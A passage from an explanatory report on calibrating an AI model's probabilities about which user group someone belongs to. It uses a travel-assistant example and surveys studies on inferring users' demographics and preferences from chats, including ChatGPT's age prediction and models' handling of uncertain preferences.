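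A common test, confidence calibration, checks only the highest probability. The assistant passes because it gives its likeliest group a 60% probability, and 60% of these users belong to that group. This test is enough if the assistant always acts on the likeliest group. But if it hedges by sending plans for the two likeliest groups, it will send the budget and luxury plans. According to its probabilities, these should suit 90% of these users, but they actually suit 70%, while the budget and business plans would have suited 90%.

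Classwise calibration tests every group's probability separately. Among users who receive probability $s$ for group $i$, a share $s$ should belong to it:

$$P(Y = i \mid p_i = s) = s \quad \text{for every group } i$$

The gaps in this batch are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, an average of 0.13, so the test detects this error, but it can miss others. *Classifier Calibration* constructs 40 cases in which all the classwise frequencies match, yet forecasts with a top probability of 0.4 are right only 35% of the time.

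The strictest standard applies to whole lists of probabilities. Of all users who receive (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% should belong to the first group, 30% to the second and 10% to the third. Checking this can take a lot of data, because the developer needs enough users for every list that the assistant produces. With probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible lists for three groups, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten.

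### Calibration within subpopulations

Even the strictest of these tests averages over all users who receive the same forecast. Suppose 1,000 users receive a forecast of 0.70 for "budget" and 700 of them are budget travellers. Of the 800 who write in English, 600 are budget travellers, or 75%. Of the 200 who write in Portuguese, only 100 are, or 50%. The forecast is calibrated overall, but it is too low for users who write in English and far too high for those who write in Portuguese.

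Multicalibration requires calibration within every subpopulation on a list, and the subpopulations may overlap. They can't be the groups the assistant is trying to predict, because all actual budget travellers are in the "budget" group and any forecast below 100% would fail. The true groups can be used to check predictions of something else, such as whether a user wants a private guide, but an assistant that can't tell the groups apart will often fail that check too. For example, its 33% forecast for the Lisbon traveller was too high for one group and too low for the other.

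*Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) measures multicalibration error by adding up the differences between forecast and outcome within each subpopulation and taking the largest total. In the example, both totals are 40 (800 × 0.05 and 200 × 0.20), although the error per user is four times as large for those who write in Portuguese. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the highest expected calibration error (ECE) within any subpopulation, here 0.20. This measure is noisier, because a small subpopulation can have a high ECE by chance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found, on data from a US census survey and a 1998 data-mining contest, that its metrics were mostly noise unless weighted by signal-to-noise ratios. With that weighting, they usually revealed miscalibration that the test on the full population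 had missed.

Writing the list of subpopulations can also be hard. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require naming the protected groups, and reports that the method is part of hundreds of models in use at Meta.

Group probabilities can have a low overall calibration error and still give unreliable estimates of differences between groups. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) estimated the race of voters in Florida from their names. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for GPT-4o's probabilities and 0.10 for those of BISG, a standard method that combines surnames with neighbourhoods. A small classifier trained on labels from a language model reached 0.03. But when the study used that classifier to estimate differences between racial groups, its intervals contained the true value for only five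 of twelve gaps in turnout and income, and for none of six gaps in party registration.

Recalibrating group probabilities doesn't necessarily make estimates of gaps between groups less biased. In an exploratory check, *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) recalibrated BISG's probabilities against people's self-reported race. Adding answers from language models improved the predictions further, but every recalibrated version gave more biased estimates of both gaps than the original BISG. Such failures probably happen because the errors are related to the outcome. If white voters register as Republicans more often than other voters with the same surname in the same neighbourhood, a probability of being white that is correct on average for all of these voters will be too low for the Republicans among them. A travel company could make the same mistake if it used group probabilities to estimate how much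 budget and luxury travellers like a plan.

### Errors that change the answer

With the payoffs from the earlier Lisbon example, the assistant should send the budget plan when the probability of "budget" is above 4/7 (about 0.57), and the spread when the probability is just below that. The company's forecasts of 0.70 and 0.90 are both too high by 0.15, and ECE counts the two errors as equally bad. But only 55% of users with a forecast of 0.70 are in the budget group, which is below the threshold, so they get the budget plan, worth 6.40 points on average, when the spread would be worth 6.55. Users with a forecast of 0.90 still get the right plan, because their true frequency of 0.75 is above the threshold.

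The harmful error can become harmless if the assistant has other options, such as asking a question. If asking loses one point, the assistant should ask whenever the probability is between 1/9 and 6/7. Both 0.70 and 0.55 are in that range, so confusing them doesn't change what the assistant does. But if it estimates 0.90 when the correct probability is 0.75, it doesn't ask when it should, and each of those users loses 0.75 points on average.

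Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, base a definition of calibration on this idea. They call probabilities decision calibrated when the loss that a decision-maker expects from them equals the loss she actually suffers:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\delta(\hat p)$ is the action chosen from the probabilities, $\hat Y$ is a group drawn from those probabilities and $Y$ is the true group. The equation has to hold for every loss on a chosen list, and for every decision rule that would be optimal under one of those losses. Payoffs can replace losses. For the travel company's assistant, using the three answers and no questions, the average payoff calculated from its probabilities is 8.02 but the actual average is 7.18, so the equation does not hold.

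Probabilities that pass the test give a decision-maker two guarantees. She can't do better by using a rule suited to another loss on the list, and she knows in advance how well she will do on average. Zhao and his co-authors show that confidence calibration is the special case in which she either names a group or says "I don't know" for a fixed loss. Classwise calibration covers decisions about one group at a time. Only the strictest standard, which compares whole lists of probabilities, covers every possible decision.

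When an assistant chooses among a limited number of actions, such as four possible answers, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and groups. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues searches for the division of forecasts among the actions that makes the average error within the parts as large as possible, corrects each part by its average error, and repeats. They tested it on images of skin lesions in seven categories, with 500 randomly generated losses and three actions. About five rounds narrowed the gap between expected and actual loss considerably, but the decisions improved only slightly. The benefit was smaller on everyday images in 1,000 categories.

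The guarantees hold only on average, not for each user. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is also computationally inefficient, even with two actions. Zhao et al. use an approximate search instead.

A developer who can't list the decisions in advance may prefer a worst-case measure. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines Calibration Decision Loss as the most that anyone could gain from recalibration in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. It proves that this loss is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. For the company's assistant, the upper limit is 0.21, or 2.1 points on a ten-point scale, but the actual gain in the three-answer example is only 0.06 points per user. A low ECE therefore limits how much recalibration could help, but a high ECE doesn't necessarily mean that it would help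 much in a particular decision.

Much of this literature uses a related quantity, swap regret, which is how much a decision-maker could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The company's assistant has no swap regret. It sends the budget plan at forecasts of both 0.70 and 0.90, and 64% of those 700 users are budget travellers, so switching them all to the spread would make things worse. Recalibration would still help because it can treat the two forecasts differently. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) defines swap regret over forecasts instead of actions, which makes it equal to the gain from recalibration.

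The small-sample problem also affects worst-case measures. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that ECE gives useful guarantees for decisions but can't be estimated reliably in many practical cases. Their alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, assesses calibration over intervals of forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues object that its guarantee covers only a restricted set of changes to the decisions, and so misses some kinds of overconfidence. They prove that no measure can both limit the regret of someone who acts on the exact probabilities and reliably approach zero for calibrated forecasts as the sample grows. They propose, roughly, that the decision-maker round the forecasts before acting. A developer who wants a testable guarantee therefore has to give up fine distinctions near the threshold. For example, an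 assistant that rounded down to the nearest tenth would treat 0.58 as 0.5 and send the spread.

### Recalibration

Once the developer has users with known groups, she can learn a function that turns the assistant's raw probabilities into better ones. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $T = 2$, the company's forecasts of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20 become 0.75, 0.60 and 0.33. The first is now right, but the second is still above the 4/7 threshold, and the third, which was right before, is now wrong. Temperature scaling can move probabilities towards 50% or away from it, but it can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. With several groups, it never changes the order of their probabilities, so it could not have corrected the assistant that confused the shares of luxury and business travellers.

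Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope and a shift. Applied to log-odds with a slope of 0.69 and a shift of −0.41, it turns the three forecasts into 0.75, 0.54 and 0.20, which almost exactly match the observed frequencies. Isotonic regression can fit any function that never decreases, and here it would reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, but that flexibility makes it more likely to fit noise in a small sample. Beta calibration fits three numbers and is a compromise between the two.

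*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) compared all four methods. Eight language models rated texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness, and the researchers collected each model's confidence that its rating was close enough to the human one. This confidence concerns the accuracy of a rating rather than membership of a group, but recalibration works the same way. Before recalibration, the confidence was poorly calibrated. GPT-5-mini's ratings agreed best with the human ones, yet its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.466.

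Relying on such confidence can make errors worse. In one case study, researchers used GPT-5-nano to rate sentences from US central bank minutes and related the ratings to inflation. Human labels gave a coefficient of 0.086, while the model's ratings gave 0.048. Keeping only the ratings with confidence above 90 lowered the coefficient to 0.026, even further from the human result. A developer who personalises only for users with high group probabilities therefore can't assume that the assistant has judged those users' groups correctly.

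Averaged over nine datasets, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from between 0.19 and 0.70 to between 0.012 and 0.040, depending on the model and the kind of confidence. The Brier scores were then between 0.133 and 0.215. These averages can conceal weak results on single datasets. On a dataset about how pleasant the emotion in a text is, two kinds of confidence from the model Qwen2.5-7B had ECEs of 0.009 and 0.012 after Platt scaling. Both were calibrated but almost uninformative, because their Brier score was 0.249 and saying "50%" every time would score 0.25.

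A low Brier score doesn't prove that a model's confidence separates right ratings from wrong ones. On a dataset about how excited or calm an emotion is, GPT-5-nano's recalibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.000 and a Brier score of 0.063. If about 93% of the ratings were right, or about 7%, a constant forecast at that rate would score roughly the same. The developer has to compare each Brier score with the score of a constant forecast at the base rate for the same dataset.

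In Wang and colleagues' averages, Platt scaling had a lower ECE and a lower Brier score than temperature scaling for every model and kind of confidence. Most of temperature scaling's Brier scores were close to 0.25, which is what one would expect if it had pushed nearly every forecast towards 50%. Wang and colleagues still prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking of the forecasts, and they describe the narrowing of the forecasts as a "resolution collapse". But Platt scaling also preserves the ranking, as long as its slope is positive. When it moves every forecast close to the base rate, this is usually because the raw confidence contained little information.

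Recalibration can also fail for lack of data. On the central bank dataset, which had only 422 sentences, one model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.030 to 0.124 after Platt scaling. An alternative that requires no human labels is to train a smaller model on a language model's ratings and confidence. This reduced GPT-5-nano's average ECE from 0.403 to 0.228, whereas Platt scaling, which needs labels, reduced it to 0.023.

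### Groups that have no true label

When groups come from clustering, a developer can't use later bookings to confirm that a user belonged to cluster 2, but she can test how well the group probabilities predict choices. She hides some of each user's choices, estimates the group probabilities from the rest, and predicts the hidden choices by averaging over the groups, as Bose and colleagues do. If the Lisbon traveller does want a private guide, the 33% forecast adds 1.11 to the log loss. If the assistant had treated her as certainly a budget traveller and predicted 10%, it would have added 2.30. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) similarly evaluates its model of individual users, using log loss, Brier score and ECE for predicted preferences.

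Cluster names don't affect these scores. If the algorithm calls budget travellers "cluster 1" in one run and "cluster 2" in the next, the average over clusters stays the same. The names matter only when the developer compares the clusters themselves, for example to see whether they reappear in new data. She first has to match them by the users they share.

A single choice reveals little about the group probabilities, because models with different probabilities can make the same prediction. Suppose one model gives a user a 54% chance of belonging to the first group and a 46% chance of belonging to the second, and estimates that 10% of the first group and 60% of the second want a guide. It predicts that 33% of such users want one. A second model, with group probabilities of 90% and 10% and estimates of 30% and 60%, also predicts 33%. Pairs of choices can separate the two models. If the same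 percentages apply to wanting a restaurant table booked weeks ahead, and the two choices are independent within each group, the first model predicts that 17% of such users want both, and the second predicts 12%. The developer should therefore score the hidden choices jointly.

Hidden choices also help determine the number of clusters. Suppose half the users belong to a group in which 10% want a guide and half to one in which 60% do. A model with a single cluster predicts 35% for everybody, which is calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.228. Identifying the two groups perfectly improves the score to 0.165. Adding more clusters than the data support eventually makes predictions for new users worse, because the model starts to fit chance patterns. But if a model merely splits budget travellers into two clusters with identical tastes, its predictions and scores stay the same. The split then matters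 only if the assistant commits to the most likely cluster.

A developer can look for errors within latent groups using the multicalibration measure in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees*, which allows a user to belong partly to each group. The Lisbon traveller would count as 0.54 of a budget traveller and 0.46 of a luxury traveller. Those weights come from the probabilities being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would be with known groups.

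User ratings allow a more direct test of the decisions. If ratings match the payoffs in the Lisbon example, the travel company's assistant expects an average rating of 8.3 from the 700 users it sends the budget plan to, but they give it 7.1. The developer can see that the assistant is overconfident without knowing anyone's group. Those ratings don't show whether the spread would have done better, because none of those users received it. To find out, she would have to send the spread to some of them, chosen at random.

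## What studies show about inferring a user's group from conversation

Researchers identified users' age brackets from conversations with 98% accuracy in one study and 52% in another. The first study used fictional users generated by language models, which were told to make the users' ages show, while the second used chat histories donated by real people. The studies also used different age brackets, but the gap is still a reason not to trust results from invented users. Both figures measure how often the best guess was right, not whether the probabilities behind the guesses are calibrated.

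### Role-played users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied whether a chatbot builds an internal picture of its user. They used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 conversations between an assistant and users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. For a male user, for example, they told the model to write a conversation that reflected his gender.

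They then fed the conversations to Llama-2-Chat and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the user's group from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and used the activations at the end of that sentence. For the "control" probes, which they built to steer the model, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message.

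The reading probes were right for 94% to 98% of the conversations held back from training, and the control probes for 91% to 96%. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations, and it did about as well. The classifier used only the frequencies of short sequences of words and characters, without a language model. The probes' accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the model keeps track of who it is talking to.

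| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Wording alone, other model's chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 categories) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender (2) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education (3) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | – |
| Socioeconomic status (3) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The reading probes' accuracies are all within the text classifier's margin of error, and the control probes are all slightly less accurate than the classifier. The classifier still scored between 0.91 and 0.98 when Garg gave it only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues are in what the invented users write.

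This undermines the argument that a probe's high accuracy shows the model has an internal picture of the user. If word counts already identify the group in 92% to 98% of cases, a probe can score only slightly higher, which is little evidence that the model has worked out anything more. Some probes do outperform simple text features by a wide margin. Garg found that the spelling of place names accounted for 61% of the variation in their coordinates worldwide, while published probes accounted for 88% to 91%.

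The re-analysis leaves open whether the model has a picture of its user because, as Garg points out, the role-played users wrote their attributes into the conversation by design. Chen and colleagues also found some evidence that word counts can't explain. They shifted the model's activations towards one group or another while it answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers and tried to tell which group each was for. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions when the shifts used the control probes, and for 80% to 93% when they used the reading probes. Shifting the activations in these directions therefore changes the model's answers, though the model could still often misjudge real users.

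An assistant can use group probabilities from either activations or word counts, as long as they still work for users who aren't playing a part. The last column of the table gives a reason to doubt that they will. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversation. For gender, accuracy may have fallen because Llama-2-Chat's conversations reveal it less clearly, since even a classifier trained on them reached only 0.77.

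Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan while a dashboard beside the chat showed the model's current guesses about them. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had a college degree, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

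The dashboard also displayed a confidence percentage for each guess, but the researchers assessed only whether the guesses matched what participants said about themselves. Each category has its own probe, so the percentages for "male" and "female" can both be high or both be low. That could help an assistant notice a user who fits none of the listed groups, but the assistant would have to convert the percentages into group probabilities before using them in Bayes' rule or to calculate an expected payoff.

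### Donated chat histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age, gender and country. The analysis covers 1,057 of these donors. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, removed every message it identified as explicitly stating the writer's demographics, such as "as a 25 year old woman". It then predicted each donor's country, gender and age bracket from the first 5% of the remaining messages, then the first 10%, and so on up to all of them.

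| Share of history read | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.6% | 72.8% | 43.4% |
| 25% | 75.1% | 74.9% | 48.7% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 51.9% |
| 100% | 81.1% | 76.1% | 52.0% |
| *Always guessing the largest group* | *43.1%* | *65.9%* | *40.1%* |

The last row, calculated from the number of donors in each group, shows the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. About two thirds of the donors were men, so the model's 76% accuracy for gender is only ten points better than calling everybody a man. For age, the model beat this baseline by about three points when given the first 5% of the history. Only country was easy to infer, partly because Brazilians tend to write in Portuguese.

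Additional history improved accuracy less than one might expect. Using the whole history instead of the first 5% raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points for gender, 9 for age and 23 for country. For Brazilian donors, accuracy fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it. An assistant that waits for more conversation to identify a user's group may therefore remain unsure for a long time.

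The first 5% of a history is also much more than an assistant has with a new user. The donors sent roughly 1,000 messages each on average, so 5% of an average history is about 50 messages. A real assistant would see the explicit statements that the researchers removed, which should help, but people seldom state their group, although they mention many things that correlate with it. About a third of all messages contained some personal information, but only 1.5% of those were mainly about age and 0.3% about gender, compared with 25% about jobs and education.

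The model's accuracy varied widely between groups. With the full history, it recognised 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It identified only 53% of the Pakistanis and none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over. When it named a country outside the study, that country was the United States or Britain 91% of the time. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it tended to associate technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people.

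The model gave the wrong label to 165 of the 360 women, but to only 56 of the 697 men. An assistant could miss this difference if it looked only at how reliable each label is, because the model was right 79% of the time when it answered "male" and 76% of the time when it answered "female". If a developer personalised answers by the inferred gender, most of the mistakes would be about women.

Zaman and Garimella did not score confidence. Their prompts asked for two or three sentences of reasoning followed by a label, and for gender the only permitted labels were male and female. The model could not report a 55% guess differently from a 95% guess, and it was not allowed to answer that it couldn't tell. The study therefore provides no basis for setting a confidence threshold above which an assistant should commit to a guess.

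The paper does report how much of a donor's history the model needed before it reached the correct answer and kept it, with a median of 5% for country and gender and 70% for age. An assistant can't use this measure as a substitute for confidence, because calculating it requires knowing the donor's group. A stable answer also isn't necessarily well-founded, since a model that called everyone a man would be correct about every man from the first message onward. It would be fairly easy to repeat the experiment with a stated probability for each label, which would show whether the model's uncertainty falls at the right rate as it reads more.

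For 212 of the Indian donors, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories and answers to further questions. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often a label is right with how many members of the group it finds. From the chat histories, the model scored 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for which party the donor had voted for. It did better on religion and income when it used searches, with best scores of 0.83 and 0.62. Income would be the most relevant of these to the Lisbon traveller, and the model often misjudged it. According to the researchers, it classed students as rich because they looked up expensive goods, and wealthy people as middle-class because they made many ordinary searches.

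### From a group to a preference

Even if an assistant could identify demographic groups perfectly, it would still need to know how much a user's group reveals about what that user wants. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well people's true, self-reported attributes predict their judgments. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and another received the text and an identification number for the rater.

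In one test, the model predicted how people it had seen in training would rate new texts. Demographics improved these predictions somewhat, and each rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. In the other test, the raters were new to the model, as a new user is to an assistant. Here, adding demographics barely improved the predictions over using the text alone.

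The two results seem to conflict, since a real link between age and judgments of politeness should help with new people too. Orlikowski and colleagues explained this by comparing raters who had a unique combination of attributes with raters who shared the same combination, and found that most of the gain came from the unique ones. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the description identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits. The model had learned little about what women, or people in their forties, have in common.

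Their evidence is limited because rating a text for politeness differs from preferring one answer to another, the raters all came from one country, and the study used only four attributes. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge an opposing 2023 result from Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and identification numbers made them worse. Still, Orlikowski and colleagues' result agrees with the earlier finding that clusters built from people's own judgments predict better than demographic groups of comparable size. It is also compatible with the finding that age groups rank language models differently, because groups can differ on average even when most of the variation lies within each group.

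The assistant can predict a preference by averaging over the groups, as it did for the Lisbon traveller and the private guide. If $p$ is the probability that a user belongs to group A rather than B, and $x$ is some preference, such as wanting technical detail, that average is

$$P(x) = P(x \mid B) + p\,\big[P(x \mid A) - P(x \mid B)\big]$$

Learning a user's group changes a prediction about their preferences only in proportion to how much the groups differ. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B want technical detail. If an assistant goes from thinking the two groups are equally likely to being certain the user is in group A, its estimate that the user wants technical detail rises only from 50% to 55%. Even if its group probabilities and predictions were perfectly calibrated, the assistant could still guess the user's preference little better than chance.

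The gap may be larger for some preferences. In the earlier work on judgments of sexism, demographic attributes explained roughly 8% of the variation. If group membership explained that much of a yes-or-no preference, and the two groups were of equal size, 64% of one group and 36% of the other would hold the preference. An assistant that knew each user's group for certain could then guess the preference correctly for 64% of users. If it identified the group correctly for only 76% of users, which is about the accuracy for gender in the donated histories, it would guess the preference correctly for 57%.

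The 57% figure is based on the assumption that mistakes about a user's group are unrelated to the user's preference, which is often false. Zaman and Garimella's model tended to misclassify women who wrote about Linux as men. If such a woman wants a technical answer, and the assistant expects men to want one, the mistake leads it to give her the answer she wants. But the useful evidence was her interest in Linux, which the assistant could have used without guessing her gender.

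### Inferring preferences directly

Many personalisation systems infer individual facts and tastes, such as "is a Java developer" or "prefers bullet points", rather than a demographic group. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) checked such inferences against human judgment. A language model listed inferences for 47 real users from a public collection of chats and 30 synthetic users from three research datasets. It gave each inference a confidence score, and the researchers discarded those below 0.4. Three annotators, who were not the users themselves, then judged whether the conversations supported the remaining 1,983 inferences. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

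They found problems with an additional 22% of the inferences when the conversations were real. So invented users make this task look easier too. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort 1,225 doubtful cases by cause:

- In 54%, the model had generalised too far. It inferred from a single translation request, for instance, that someone was learning French.
- In 20%, the visible part of the conversation contained no evidence for the inference.
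- In 16%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, as when it credited someone with the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter.

All of these had passed the confidence cutoff. An assistant that made the same mistakes would raise its estimate that a user belongs to a group because of evidence that deserves little or no weight. Checking the inferences afterwards can help. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments to flag unsupported inferences, then sent those back to the language model for revision. In a trial with 250 inferences, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. Some of that improvement may come from weaker claims. "Once asked for a French translation" is easier to accept than "is learning French", but it is less useful for predicting what the user will want next.

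A correct inference can still be irrelevant to the request. When asked which attributes should influence the answer to a new prompt, the annotators each chose about 20% of them, while language models chose 40% to 60%. Before additional training, one model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

Zhang and colleagues gave five language models only the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant, and asked for personalised answers. The annotators rated 54.6% of these as equal to or worse than a generic answer. They were rating on behalf of strangers, and the users themselves might have judged differently. Even so, better inference alone probably wouldn't make personalisation worthwhile, because the models already had the attributes that people thought mattered.

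### Age prediction in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to predict whether ChatGPT users were under 18. If it was not confident about a user's age or had incomplete information, it would default to the under-18 experience, which has stricter rules about matters such as graphic sexual content. Adults would be able to prove their age. When the roll-out began in January 2026, OpenAI said that the system considers how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and their stated age.

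When a user's age group determines which protections apply, the weak link between demographics and preferences matters much less. A 16-year-old who would prefer the adult version still gets the protected one, because the rule depends on her age. The assistant only has to estimate the user's age group and decide how much doubt to tolerate.

The default makes sense if one of the two possible errors is much more harmful than the other. Treating an adult as a teenager is irritating and can be insulting, but the adult can correct it by proving her age, though she gives up some privacy. Treating a teenager as an adult could expose him to serious harm. If that error is 19 times as harmful, then under the threshold rule from the Lisbon example, the system should give the adult version only to users who are more than 95% likely to be adults. A user with an estimated 90% chance of being an adult would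 get the under-18 version.

Such a rule will restrict many adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system wrongly gives the adult version to 5% of minors and the restricted version to 20% of adults (these rates are invented). Five minors would get the adult version, and 95 minors and 180 adults would get the restricted one, so about two thirds of restricted users would be adults. Overall accuracy would be 81.5%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the restricted users are adults.

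The research on inferring age doesn't show how well a system can distinguish minors from adults. Zaman and Garimella's age brackets begin at 18, and the adolescents in Chen and colleagues' study were invented. If OpenAI's system also tends to read contemporary interests as a sign of youth, it would be more likely to give adults the restricted version, and defaulting to that version would make this error more common.

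When evidence about a user's age is inconclusive, OpenAI's default is to restrict the user. Anthropic's guidance for Claude instead warns against unfounded assumptions about age.

OpenAI can't measure both kinds of age error from complaints alone. An adult wrongly given the restricted version has a reason to prove her age, so that mistake usually comes to light, but a 15-year-old in the adult version has no reason to report it. Counting appeals would therefore reveal mostly the less serious mistakes. To find the more serious ones, the company would need a sample of users whose ages it knew independently.

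## Acting on the likeliest guess: what assistants do and what users want

ChatGPT applies its under-18 rules when its prediction of a user's age is uncertain. Language models have no such default for uncertainty about a user's tastes, and they mostly respond as if those tastes were known. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Southern California, measured how often models do this and how often people want them to.

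The researchers classify a preference as established if the user has stated it and nothing has contradicted it, uncertain if the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced what the user said before. Of their five strategies, "exploiting" means acting directly on the preference, and so committing to a single taste. The other four are eliciting, confirming, hedging and recalibrating, which appeared in the example of the user who preferred savoury food.

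One of the study's invented users, Beverley, organises alumni reunions in Coventry and usually books three-star hotels. When she plans a weekend at the cricket, the assistant should suggest three-star hotels without asking. She then says that "we might push the boat out a bit" for a reunion weekend, but that nothing is decided. The assistant should now ask whether to stay with three stars or go a step up. By the next session she prefers four stars, so the assistant should no longer budget for three.

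To find out what people want in each state, the researchers showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages. Three annotators read each dialogue and picked their favourite among replies that used different strategies. When the preference was established, they chose the reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, they chose that reply only 8.5% of the time, and the rest of their choices went to confirming (28.4%), eliciting (27.0%), hedging (26.6%) and recalibrating (9.5%). When the preference had been revised, they chose the reply that acted on the old one 6.2% of the time, and each of the other four strategies between 20% and 26% of the time.

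The annotators agreed much more about what to avoid than about what to do instead. Even the most popular strategy under uncertainty was the favourite in fewer than three cases out of ten. But confirming and eliciting, which both involve asking a question, together drew 55.4%, about twice as much as hedging. That fits the Lisbon example, where hedging was worthwhile only if asking was too burdensome or wouldn't work. However, the annotators were reading somebody else's conversation and didn't have to answer even one question, let alone several in a day, so their choices may overstate how much users like being asked.

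### What models do

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent 250 people, 50 for each language, plan 10 to 14 conversations for each, and play them in those conversations. The plans included changes in preference at set points. Three other language models judged how clearly the user had revealed each preference, and the researchers combined those judgments with the plan to label the state of the evidence at each of 25,006 turns.

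Eight models then did two tasks. In one, they chose among four replies, two of which used an acceptable strategy. In the other, they wrote their own reply, and language models classified its main strategy. The acceptable strategies were those annotators had favoured: exploiting for established preferences; eliciting, confirming or hedging for uncertain ones; and anything except exploiting for revised ones. The researchers call the share of acceptable replies "strategy calibration", but it doesn't measure whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

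| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices that favoured acting on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Models' own replies that mainly did so | 83% | 59% | 52% |
| Own replies with an acceptable strategy | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Multiple-choice picks with an acceptable strategy | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Own replies with an acceptable strategy, when told which to use | 96.4% | 93.1% | 94.0% |

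GPT-5.4 did best under uncertainty, using an acceptable strategy in 62% of its own replies, and Qwen3-8B did worst, at 22%. Newer models may do better, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began rolling out in July 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

The multiple-choice scores are much higher partly because half the options were right, so a random choice would be correct half the time. A model that identified the right answer in 65% of uncertain cases and chose at random in the others would score 82.4%. After allowing for guesses, the gap between recognising a suitable reply and writing one falls from 45 to about 28 percentage points in these cases, and disappears for established preferences.

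The scoring is also strict about mixed replies. In uncertain cases, 91% of replies acted on the old preference at least in part, often alongside a question or an alternative. Suggesting a three-star hotel and then asking whether Beverley would like something grander seems reasonable, but it counts as a failure if the suggestion dominates. When the researchers instead credited any reply that contained an acceptable strategy, the average under uncertainty rose to just under 50%, so about half of the replies contained no question, check or alternative.

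Simulated users accepted fewer replies when the models chose a poor strategy. In uncertain cases, they accepted 44% of replies. This rose to 59%, as high as the rate for established preferences, when the researchers told the models which strategy to use. Other factors also mattered, since Opus 4.7 chose an acceptable strategy less often than GPT-5.4 under uncertainty (45% against 62%), but the simulated users accepted more of its replies (66% against 52%).

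All these acceptance rates come from a language model playing a person. The researchers checked the language models' labels against human annotators' labels, and the two agreed fairly well on which replies were acceptable (a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A greater limitation for an assistant that works with preference groups is that the study covers individual tastes, most of which the user has mentioned at some point. An assistant that is 54% sure should also often act differently from one that is 90% sure, but the study uses a single label for uncertainty, so its results can't show at what level of confidence the assistant should change what it does.

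### Why prompts fail and training helps

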